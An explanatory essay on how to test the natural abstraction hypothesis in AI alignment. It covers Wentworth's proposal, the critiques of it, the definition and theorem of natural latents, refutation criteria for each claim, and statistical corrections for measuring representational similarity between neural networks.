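# Confounds and refutation criteria in tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis

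## What the hypothesis claims and why agreement alone does not test it

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world allows compact high-level summaries, and that a wide range of cognitive systems learn approximately the same ones. A cognitive system here is anything that builds an internal model of its surroundings to predict or act, such as an animal or a trained neural network.

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. His interest was practical. People care about trees, cars and other people, none of which appear in a physicist's list of particles. If AI systems come to divide the world into roughly the same things, people can hope to find those things represented inside a system and refer to them precisely. Otherwise, somebody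 has to build a translation for each system first, and there may be no good one.

### A gear and its atoms

An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most detail and keeps what certain predictions require. For example, one can work out a rotating gear's angular velocity from almost any small patch of its metal by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms, so that their thermal motion cancels, and dividing by the patch's distance from the axle. A patch on the far side gives the same answer, so the gear holds many copies of its angular velocity. It holds, in effect, only one copy of a particular atom's thermal motion, because nothing on the far side of the gear reveals that motion.

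The example is Wentworth's, and Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner developed it in a 2023 review of his work. They also explain why different minds might settle on the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise swamps those movements before they could affect the mouse in any way it could predict. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, so even an animal with quite different aims would do better to track the cat's position than its hairs. According to this argument, most cognitive systems have to predict similar things, and few summaries are good for predicting them.

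### Wentworth's plan for a test

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims and proposed an experiment for each. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary captures the information that matters far away. To test it, he would run a detailed simulation of a realistic system and count the numbers needed to hold the information that reaches distant parts. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language, so the same simulation should yield summaries a person would recognise. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of cognitive system learn the same summaries. To test it, he would train a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the predictor.

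The first obstacle was calculating the information that survives over a distance. Doing this by brute force means integrating over all the noisy variables in between, which is infeasible for any realistic system. Wentworth therefore wanted to build tools before running tests. The final tool was to be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in whatever environment it operates in and reports them in a standard format. The final test of the hypothesis would be to run the thermometer on the real world and see whether it found recognisable objects.

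In an early follow-up, Wentworth generated a random network of variables, each a linear function of its neighbours plus noise, and picked two distant regions of 110 variables. The statistical relationship between the regions could be captured in three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result supports abstractability in a toy world, but it could not test human-compatibility because nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network. The linear method also did not lead to the general tool he wanted.

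A reader who reviewed the 2021 post on the forum where it appeared asked what would count as success or failure in this testing. The post has no worked-out answer, and many of the later problems come from that omission.

### One background claim and four others

Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the hypothesis more finely, into a background claim and four bolder claims that depend on it. The background claim is that our universe abstracts well. For example, engineers can ignore the electrons in a chip and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit, losing very little predictive power at each step. Hardly anyone disputes some version of this background claim.

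The subset claim is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of one limited set of abstractions. One system may track a gear's angular velocity and another its mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. In 2023, it was still unclear which systems count as "most".

The discreteness claim says that the stock of abstractions consists of separate items rather than a continuum. Let ω be the gear's angular velocity and T its temperature. A system could in principle track only the product ω<sup>α</sup>T<sup>β</sup>, for some numbers α and β, instead of tracking ω and T themselves. Varying α and β continuously gives an endless family of slightly different abstractions, each a legitimate summary of the gear. According to the discreteness claim, real systems use ω and T rather than such mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow the boundaries between abstractions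 to be somewhat fuzzy, provided that neighbouring abstractions remain distinct.

Both claims could be true and people and machines could still fail to understand one another, since two systems might draw on the same stock but pick items that barely overlap. The learnability claim addresses this problem: any sufficiently general system can learn any item in the stock once it matters to that system. For example, someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but acquires it from a few examples on the first snowy day. One caveat is that a much larger system might track things in more detail than a human brain can hold.

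Finally, the human-and-model claim is that humans and machine-learning models both draw on this stock, though humans need not use all of it.

Wentworth has also proposed mathematical definitions of the items in the stock. The most recent is natural latents, which he developed with David Lorell. The four claims could still hold even if these definitions turned out to be wrong.

### What there is to compare inside a network

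Most tests of these claims compare artificial neural networks, because researchers can inspect their internals and train many of them. A network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Afterwards, each input produces a pattern of internal activity, which is the network's representation of that input. A feature is a single property of the input that the network encodes, such as the presence of an eye in a photograph. Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of possible activity, because high-level concepts often behave like approximately straight directions in that space (*How are linear representations learned?*, 2026). The random seed is the number that fixes a training run's chance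 elements, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Many different settings of the weights would usually fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends partly on the seed and partly on the inductive bias, the learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others.

The obvious experiment is to train several networks separately and see whether they learn the same representations or features (convergence) or different ones (divergence). But either outcome can occur whether or not natural abstractions exist.

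### Four ways a comparison can come out

The agreement that proponents have in mind is caused by the world itself. Wentworth's standard example, which he sets out again in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only features of the starting state that help with prediction are the quantities that collisions leave unchanged: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on those few numbers. If two networks learned to predict the gas and both encoded its energy, the physics of the gas would explain their agreement.

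Networks can also agree when they have learned nothing about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and included untrained models with random weights as a control. The untrained models, which could not have learned any concepts, scored as more similar to one another than the trained ones did. The paper attributes a substantial part of the similarity to their shared design, the transformer.

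Disagreement is no easier to interpret than agreement. Suppose natural abstractions exist, and one network trains on photographs from the Alps while another trains on photographs from the Sahara. Only the first will have a feature for snow. The hypothesis permits this, since the subset claim allows systems to learn different subsets and the learnability claim applies only once an item matters to the system. Differences in the senses also cause disagreement. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay that offers a weaker rival to Wentworth's view, predicts that animals or machines that rely on vision will learn different abstractions from those that rely on sonar or smell. A network may also lack the capacity (size and training) to represent everything in its data.

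If there were no natural abstractions, we would expect learners to disagree, because many internal arrangements would do the same job and each learner would settle on whichever its own biases favoured. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) offers a possible example. It compares two networks that output the same picture of a skull, one from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and the other trained conventionally by gradient descent. Their internal representations differ dramatically. The evolved network comes close to a unified, well-factored representation, while the conventional one is fractured and entangled. A proponent could fairly object that drawing one skull puts very little pressure on a network to model anything. That may be right, but the same objection could explain away almost any divergence unless someone specifies beforehand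 how much pressure is enough.

### Confounds and the weight of evidence

A confound is a cause other than the one under test that could produce the same result. The main possible confounds for agreement are shared data, shared design and shared training methods. On shared data, *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* argues that current AI systems converge on a human-scale world that has already passed through human instruments and theories. The usual possible confound for disagreement is partial learning, as with the snow.

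It helps to be exact about how much a result is worth when a confound is in play. Let E be the result, H the hypothesis and R some rival explanation. The strength of E as evidence is the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | R),

that is, how probable the result is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. A ratio well above one favours the hypothesis and a ratio well below one favours the rival. A ratio of one leaves the question exactly where it was, however striking the result looks.

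The ratio always compares the hypothesis with a particular rival, so the same finding can be strong evidence against one rival and almost no evidence against another. Suppose two language models trained on much the same web pages share thousands of features. This result would be very improbable if networks learned more or less arbitrary internal features, so it strongly favours natural abstractions over that rival. Another rival is that networks copy the categories of the people who wrote the web pages. The result is about as probable under this rival as under natural abstractions, so it provides almost no evidence for choosing between them.

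*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this objection to most of the evidence so far. It proposes instead that learners agree when they face similar pressures in similar environments, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies, and that this agreement may break down when the architecture or training changes. This account also predicts most of the convergence that researchers have reported. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter needs a result that is likely under one but not the other, such as agreement that persists when the data, architecture and training method all change.

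### The missing experiments

In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth regarded it as mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. Almost two years after the announcement, the work had produced little besides theorems. The three reviewers doubted that the theory was bringing tests closer, and thought that ordinary research on the internals of neural networks was already making progress on the same question.

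Wentworth agreed with much of their critique. He replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments only to the extent that they told him something about the right answer. He said the details he had not yet worked out were exactly those where it is hard to tell whether one is measuring the right thing. This is a reasonable defence of not rushing, but it also implies that he did not yet have a measurement whose failure would have counted against his view.

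Wentworth's next serious attempt did not supply one. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he and Lorell spent three to four months, in late 2023 and early 2024, on an image editor that would let users adjust natural latents inside an image-generating network. If the theory matched human concepts, the edits should have felt like changing things in the picture. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth called the project a major mistake because they learned so little from it. They could infer little from the failure because it was likely whether the theory was right or wrong. They had deliberately taken the easiest and hackiest option at every turn, and they expected even a correct theory to need many rounds of revision before it worked in practice.

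The obvious experiment is to train networks of several designs on several datasets and look for convergence in what they represent. At the end of 2025, Wentworth still described the approach closest to this as "wide open". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time equivalents work in this area.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that increasingly capable models converge toward a common representation of reality. Many experiments on convergence have followed under that name, so the 2023 complaint is now partly out of date. But most of these experiments measure how similar two representations are overall, and a high score does not establish that the networks share a discrete set of abstractions.

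Researchers also disagree about whether similarity scores show convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get inflated similarity scores, and that much of the apparent convergence disappears when the scores are corrected. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, judged the evidence for convergence between text and image models substantially weaker than later work had suggested. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) attributed part of the disagreement to the sides' different standards for agreement, and concluded that the question of global convergence remains open.

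## Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood asked what it would take to refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argued that if two cognitive systems didn't share an abstraction, defenders would hardly ever count this against the hypothesis, because they could always attribute the disagreement to some difference between the systems. He thinks that systems that do share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike, and that the world has little to do with it.

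### Four conditions for agreement

The two systems being compared seem to need similar senses. If two learners are identical except that one sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, only the first will form an abstraction for blue, and that difference would not count against the hypothesis. The systems must also live in similar environments. A Sentinel Islander, whose people are isolated from the rest of the world, has no abstraction for a laptop because he has never come across one.

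Physical limits and selection pressures matter too. No amount of information about Bulgarian history would give a tarantula an abstraction for Bulgaria, because its nervous system can't support one. Finally, the systems must have similar goals. Honeybees have an abstraction for the dance another bee uses to signal the distance to nectar, because their goal is to collect nectar. People learned to read the dance only through years of deliberate study.

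With all four conditions added, the hypothesis is that a wide variety of systems will converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood doubts that this leaves much variety. He thinks it comes dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, which is that systems converge if they are identical in every respect.

Harwood sees three ways a defender could respond. The first is to name particular abstractions that survive every change of senses, constraints and goals. The second is to measure how similar two systems have to be. Alex Altair, whose conversations with Harwood prompted the essay, suggested that small changes in a system's goals might barely alter its abstractions, and that only exponentially different goals would alter them a lot. The third is to hold that the world has an objective set of abstractions but drop the claim that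 most systems use it, just as general relativity may be the right account of gravity even though many intelligent agents will never need it.

### A game with thirty-six pixels

Bees differ from people in their senses and processing power as well as in their goals. Harwood also describes a simple game in which two systems can differ in only one respect at a time. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Then the board resets to a random pattern.

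One program that plays perfectly has separate rules for every pixel, with two cases for each of the 36 pixels, or 72 in all. For example, when the cursor is at row 1, column 1, the program flips the pixel if it is white and then moves on, and if the pixel is black, it just moves on. A much shorter program has only four cases, because it checks only the colour of the pixel and whether the cursor is in the top or bottom half. Harwood expects that a system trained under a heavy penalty for long programs would form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and that a system trained without the penalty would not. Since both play perfectly, an experimenter could find the difference only by looking inside them.

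To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines two players with the same senses, board and limit on length. Player A uses the scoring rule above. Player B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. He expects A to form categories for the two halves, and B for the rim and the middle.

These two divisions of the board are unrelated. The inner square takes up 8 of the 18 pixels in the top half and 8 of the 18 in the bottom half, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it lies on the rim. A board that A has coloured perfectly would score 18 out of 36 under B's rule, the same as the average for a random board.

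It is reasonable to expect the players to differ in this way without running the game. But even the long program uses some abstraction. A table covering every situation would need an entry for each of the 2<sup>36</sup> possible boards and each of the 36 cursor positions, about 2.5 trillion in all. The 72-case program is much smaller because, like the four-case program, it does not use the 35 pixels that are not under the cursor. The board is also unusual because its pixels start out random, so no part of it helps to predict any other part, and all of the structure comes from the scoring rules. Wentworth's argument for convergence was about information that survives over a distance, and the board contains no such information.

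### How defenders replied

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, one defender of the hypothesis accepted only one of the four conditions outright, which is that the systems must face mostly the same environment. The defender said the systems' senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the systems must become before they agree. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. Another commenter made the similar point that people who are both deaf and blind can learn to work with the abstractions everybody else uses.

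The same defender rejected the remaining two conditions, that systems have similar constraints and similar goals, and said that a failure to converge when these differ is "one of the most canonical things" that would falsify the hypothesis. The defender added that the constraints and goals have to reward fairly general abilities, and that the system has to actually acquire them.

The proviso excludes the pixel game, since colouring a small board doesn't reward anything general. Narrow or weak agents typically use only some of the natural abstractions, so A and B might have picked different ones. The defender added that the discreteness claim still predicts that such agents won't use a continuum of abstractions.

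Harwood then asked whether other abstractions are merely unhelpful in practice, or whether it is close to impossible to model the world with them. The defender replied that a system could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but it might need exponentially more computing power, training data, or both. On this view, reasoning that is correct and needs little computation and data uses natural abstractions. A third participant suggested that naturalness might then be a matter of degree, and that the strong form of the hypothesis would be that the computation and data needed change in jumps from one abstraction to the next.

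Another commenter put both players on the same board. Player A now has to predict which pixels B will flip, so A needs the categories "outer rim" and "middle square" even though A's own goal doesn't involve them. This is a good counterexample to the view that systems need similar goals to share abstractions. It also shows that naturalness depends on what counts as the environment, since all four categories are natural if it includes the players and none are if it is only the board. But if the players are included, A learns B's categories because B uses them, and a language model trained to predict human writing is in much the same position as A.

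The defenders' version of the hypothesis is not trivial, because it rules out lasting disagreement between general systems with different goals. But it includes no test of generality, so if a capable system lacked some abstraction, a defender could always reply that the system was not general enough. The word "most" creates a similar problem. A reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's review complained that defenders could dismiss any awkward case by saying that the hypothesis covers only most cognitive systems. Wentworth's working answer at the time was that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include brains shaped by evolution and networks trained in small steps. This answer narrows the class of systems but doesn't specify how capable a system has to be.

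### Natural latents

Saying which abstractions are in the stock, regardless of who has learned them, requires a definition that refers only to the world. Natural latents are the most developed attempt at one. A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but is used to explain observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin with the observable parts of a system, X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>n</sub>, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions.

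The condition they call mediation is that the parts are independent of one another once Λ is known:

P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × … × P(X<sub>n</sub> | Λ).

The other condition, redundancy, is that any single part is enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X<sub>j</sub>) = 0 for every j.

Here H(Λ | X<sub>j</sub>) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after X<sub>j</sub> is observed. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Well-separated chunks of the gas give nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about that of another.

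Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so each comes with an error term:

D<sub>KL</sub>( P(X, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) ∏<sub>j</sub> P(X<sub>j</sub> | Λ) ) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub>,

H(Λ | X<sub>j</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>red</sub> for every j.

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the true probabilities are from what they would be if the parts were exactly independent given Λ.

Some systems have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from each part of the system alone (redundancy) and the parts are independent once that quantity is known (mediation). Suppose that two weather stations each record rain on half of all days, and that their records agree on 90 percent of days. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each record alone, and a constant accounts for none of the 0.53 bits of information that the stations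 share each day. If Λ is instead the first station's record, mediation holds exactly, but somebody who has only the second record still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. Whether either choice counts as an approximate natural latent depends on the errors allowed, so an experimenter who sets those errors after seeing the data can choose whether to find one.

The definition also explains the pixel game. On a random board the pixels are independent, so a constant meets both conditions and there is nothing of interest to learn. But suppose someone finds a finished board and doesn't know whether A or B coloured it. They can identify the player from either the left side or the right side, and once they know the player, neither side gives further information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent. This fits the reply that the players' categories become natural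 once the players are part of the environment.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but explain their observations with different latents, Λ<sub>A</sub> and Λ<sub>B</sub>, which both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that Λ<sub>A</sub> is a function of Λ<sub>B</sub>, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ<sub>A</sub> is a natural latent.

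The exact case has a short proof. If Λ<sub>A</sub> is natural, it can be computed from X<sub>1</sub> alone and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone. Given Λ<sub>B</sub>, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent, so the two computed values must be independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ<sub>A</sub> has only one possible value once Λ<sub>B</sub> is known. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use. Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub>, because each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X<sub>1</sub> alone and of X<sub>2</sub> alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other.

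With errors, the guarantee becomes

H(Λ<sub>A</sub> | Λ<sub>B</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>,

where ε<sub>med</sub> is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε<sub>red</sub> is the redundancy error of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Somebody flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε<sub>med</sub> is zero. Now consider which side came up more often in the first batch. A person who has seen only the second batch can nearly always tell, and has an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, most of it from coins that are very close to fair. By the theorem, somebody who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

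The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, that they divide the world into the same two parts, and that Bob's latent accounts for the whole relationship between those parts. Even then, Bob may not have Alice's concept, because he could store X<sub>1</sub> in full. If X<sub>1</sub> is the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of gas, then temperature is a function of what Bob has stored, even though he has no abstraction for temperature. The theorem shows when translation from Bob's latent to Alice's must be possible, which is weaker than showing that different minds arrive at the same abstractions.

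Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why systems would converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so systems that can pass along only a little information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so systems that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. These expectations are reasonable, but only experiments can show whether brains and trained networks meet them. The paper treats widespread convergence as an observed fact, citing earlier comparisons of neural networks and how easily babies learn words, but a test of the hypothesis can't assume it.

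### The choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in 2023 that all such definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. For example, two particles on a line might always be on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant, since it can be determined from either one. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector from one particle to the other. The side can then be determined only from the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant.

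The difference can be large. If the two positions follow bell curves of equal width and have a correlation of 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits of information. The centre of mass and the distance vector share none, although together they describe the same particles.

Wentworth replied that the universe comes with a strongly preferred way to divide it, because causes act locally and an agent's senses do not normally mix five distant patches of space. What the patches share does not depend on how one describes the contents of each patch. One reviewer was not persuaded, because a centre of mass combines distant particles and is still an ordinary quantity in physics. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have settled on the same division, so it does not resolve this disagreement.

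Whether numbers count as natural abstractions may depend on how the experimenter divides the world into variables. One of the people who answered Harwood gave the counting numbers as an obvious example of natural abstractions. But a reader of the 2023 review pointed out that if a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are lying on the floor, no single one of them reveals that there are three. If the objects are the variables, the number three fails the redundancy condition. It might pass if each variable were a collection of three things, but then the experimenter has chosen the variables to get the desired answer. An experimenter therefore needs to choose a division before looking for natural latents, and it would be sensible to check whether the results hold under other reasonable divisions.

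### Information that a system cannot use

Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that two systems can share information without being able to use it. Suppose that one network stores a random 256-bit string and another stores the same string scrambled by a one-way permutation, which a computer can carry out quickly but cannot feasibly undo. In information-theoretic terms the networks share all 256 bits, because each string determines the other. But recovering the original by brute force could take up to 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, so in practice the second network does not have the original string.

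When people say that two minds have the same concept, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy. Entropy and mutual information do not measure how easy the translation is, and one latent can be a function of another even if that function is hard to compute.

A test therefore has to limit how powerful a method the experimenter may use to extract an abstraction from a system. A method that is too powerful can find almost anything. One could train a large network to identify dogs from the raw pixels of a photograph, but that wouldn't mean the pixels already contained an abstraction for dogs. If the method is too weak, it will miss concepts that the system uses but encodes in an unexpected way. A common compromise is to look for linear directions in a network's activity, which assumes that the network encodes concepts that way. That assumption may sometimes be wrong.

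### Useful or unique

A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". The useful version says that short summaries are enough for many predictions. Wentworth's example of a sled on a slope, whose speed depends on perhaps a dozen variables out of the billions that might have mattered, supports only this version. The unique version adds that there is only one such set of summaries, so people and AI systems will end up with the same one. The reader took competing schools in science as evidence against the unique version.

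Another reader brought up traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island off to one side of the route and track how it moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding charts drawn from above. Both methods are useful because they get boats to the right island, but they represent the voyage differently.

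Wentworth answered this kind of case by arguing that goals affect which abstractions a mind picks, but not which ones are available. One objection was that small differences in values, training or senses ought to produce slightly different concepts, which would leave no discrete set to pick from. He replied with an example of points on a page that form six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. One algorithm might find the six clumps, another the three columns and another the two rows, and their boundaries would differ slightly, but we would not expect a whole range of groupings in between. On this view, the unique version of the hypothesis is too strong as a claim about the abstractions any particular mind uses, and should apply to the set of available abstractions instead.

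### What each claim forbids

Before training anything, an experimenter has to choose the environment and its division into parts, the systems to compare, the method for extracting abstractions from them, and how much error to allow. The experimenter also needs a measure of general ability that does not refer to the abstractions under test, because otherwise any failure to learn one could be attributed to a lack of generality. The experimenter can then state each of the four claims so that some possible result would refute it.

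To test the subset claim, a researcher can examine systems one after another, all in the same environment but with different designs and goals, and list every distinct abstraction that helps any of them predict. Two abstractions count as the same if each can be read from the other within the allowed error. The claim is true if the list stops growing while it is still short, and false if the list keeps growing in proportion to the number of systems. For instance, if 100 networks each hold 50 abstractions, the list might level off at around 80, or it might approach 5,000 because the networks share almost none.

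The gear and its mixtures ω<sup>α</sup>T<sup>β</sup> can be used to test the discreteness claim. The test would use many systems that can each store only one number, and gradually shift their goal from predicting the gear's rotation to predicting its heat. Systems that can store two numbers would not work, because anything that stores both ω and T also has the information for every mixture of them. If the claim is true, the exponents α and β will cluster at a few separate values, with clear gaps between them. The claim fails if each small change of goal produces a small change in the exponents all the way from ω to T. Proponents would have to agree in advance that such small systems count.

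According to the learnability claim, any system that passes the test of general ability will acquire any item in the stock, within the allowed error, once its data contain the item and its goals depend on it. The claim is false if a general system has the data, the incentive and spare capacity, but never acquires an abstraction that other systems have learned. An experimenter can check for spare capacity by enlarging the system. In Harwood's example, it would be evidence against the hypothesis if the Sentinel Islander moved to a city, worked as a programmer and used a laptop ten hours a day, but still had no abstraction for a laptop.

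Researchers can test the human-and-model claim by listing everyday human concepts alongside made-up categories that are equally common and equally complex. They then train models to predict the same surroundings as well as people can, without human labels or writing. If the claim is true, the human concepts can be read out of these models within the allowed error, and much more easily than the made-up categories. A model that predicts as well as people do but yields "tree" or "car" no more easily than a matched made-up category would refute the claim.

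## Measuring agreement between networks without inflating it

All of these tests need a numerical measure of how far two systems agree, which is hard to get for neural networks. One network might encode each input with 768 numbers and another with 3,200. Even when the counts match, the tenth number in one network has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. If both represent a photograph of a spaniel as similar to one of a terrier and very different from one of a lorry, they agree to that extent, even if their internal numbers differ.

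### Two measures of similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of inputs into account. Suppose n inputs go through both networks. Let X be a table of the first network's activity, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same for the second. Subtracting each column's average gives X<sub>c</sub> and Y<sub>c</sub>. The most common version, linear CKA, is then

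CKA(X, Y) = ‖X<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Y<sub>c</sub>‖² / (‖X<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup>X<sub>c</sub>‖ × ‖Y<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Y<sub>c</sub>‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. One can get the same number by making an n-by-n table for each network, showing how similar it treats each pair of inputs as being, and then comparing the two tables entry by entry. Rotating a network's activity or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not.

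Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) considers only the inputs that are closest together. For each input i, let N<sub>X</sub>(i) and N<sub>Y</sub>(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the two networks. The score is the average fraction that the two lists share:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |N<sub>X</sub>(i) ∩ N<sub>Y</sub>(i)| / k.

If k is 10 and the lists share three inputs on average, the score is 0.3. The distances to the neighbours don't affect the score.

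The main dispute over these measures concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' claim that networks' representations converge, even when one network trains on images and another on text. Their evidence included a finding that stronger language models had higher neighbour agreement (k = 10) with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia.

### The chance floor

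Two networks that have nothing in common can reach a CKA of 0.5, which sounds like substantial agreement. The chance floor is the score that unrelated representations would get from the same procedure.

To work it out for CKA, let X and Y be independent random noise, each with d columns drawn from a standard bell curve. Each entry of X<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Y<sub>c</sub> averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. There are d² entries, so the numerator averages (n − 1)d². In X<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup>X<sub>c</sub>, the d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal also have squares that average n − 1. The d entries on the diagonal are sums of squares and are much larger, with squares that average (n − 1)(n + 1). All the squared entries together come to (n − 1)d(n + d). The same holds for Y, so the floor is approximately

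(n − 1)d² / [(n − 1)d(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, the floor is 0.2 for networks of width 256, 0.5 for width 1,024 and 0.8 for width 4,096.

The floor rises because random points in a space of many dimensions are nearly all at right angles to one another. Each network's table of similarities then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. A variant called unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal.

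Activity in real networks varies much more in some directions than in others. For normally distributed data, the isotropic formula still works if d is the effective number of dimensions, which is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. A layer of width 4,096 with 50 effective dimensions has a floor of about 0.05. Using more inputs also lowers the floor. With 100,000 inputs, it would be 0.04 even if activity varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions.

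Networks that do share something also get inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width of such noisy representations grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the true value is. Two networks whose true CKA is 0.25 can therefore look almost identical.

The floor for neighbour agreement is much lower. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. That chance is the floor, and with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs it is just under 0.01. It doesn't depend on the networks' width, and the experimenter chooses k.

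### The best of many layers

A network processes its input in successive layers, each with its own representation. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

This favours deep networks. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers follow a bell curve centred on the floor. The best of 100 independent scores will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the floor, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Two ten-layer networks give 100 comparisons, while a 25-layer and a 40-layer network give 1,000. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the gain is smaller than this, but it still grows with depth. Gröger and colleagues simulated networks from pure noise and found that the highest CKA was clearly larger with 128 layers than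 with two.

More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so raw scores would rise with capability even if the models were not converging. The rise in raw CKA is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues remove both effects by rerunning the whole analysis on shuffled data. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure has four steps:

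1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they go with the wrong images, using the same shuffle for every layer. Recompute every pair of layers and again keep the highest score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put all the scores in order, including T, and find the threshold τ that cuts off the top 5 percent. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
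4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Shuffling preserves each network's width, depth and spread of activity, and destroys only the match between the inputs. If the networks were unrelated, the true pairing would be equivalent to another random shuffle, so T would exceed the threshold at most 5 percent of the time.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose two narrow networks score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20, and two wide ones score 0.88 with a threshold of 0.80. The corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so the narrow pair agrees more. The shuffling should also cover the entire search, because when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the best, the scores for pure noise were still too high.

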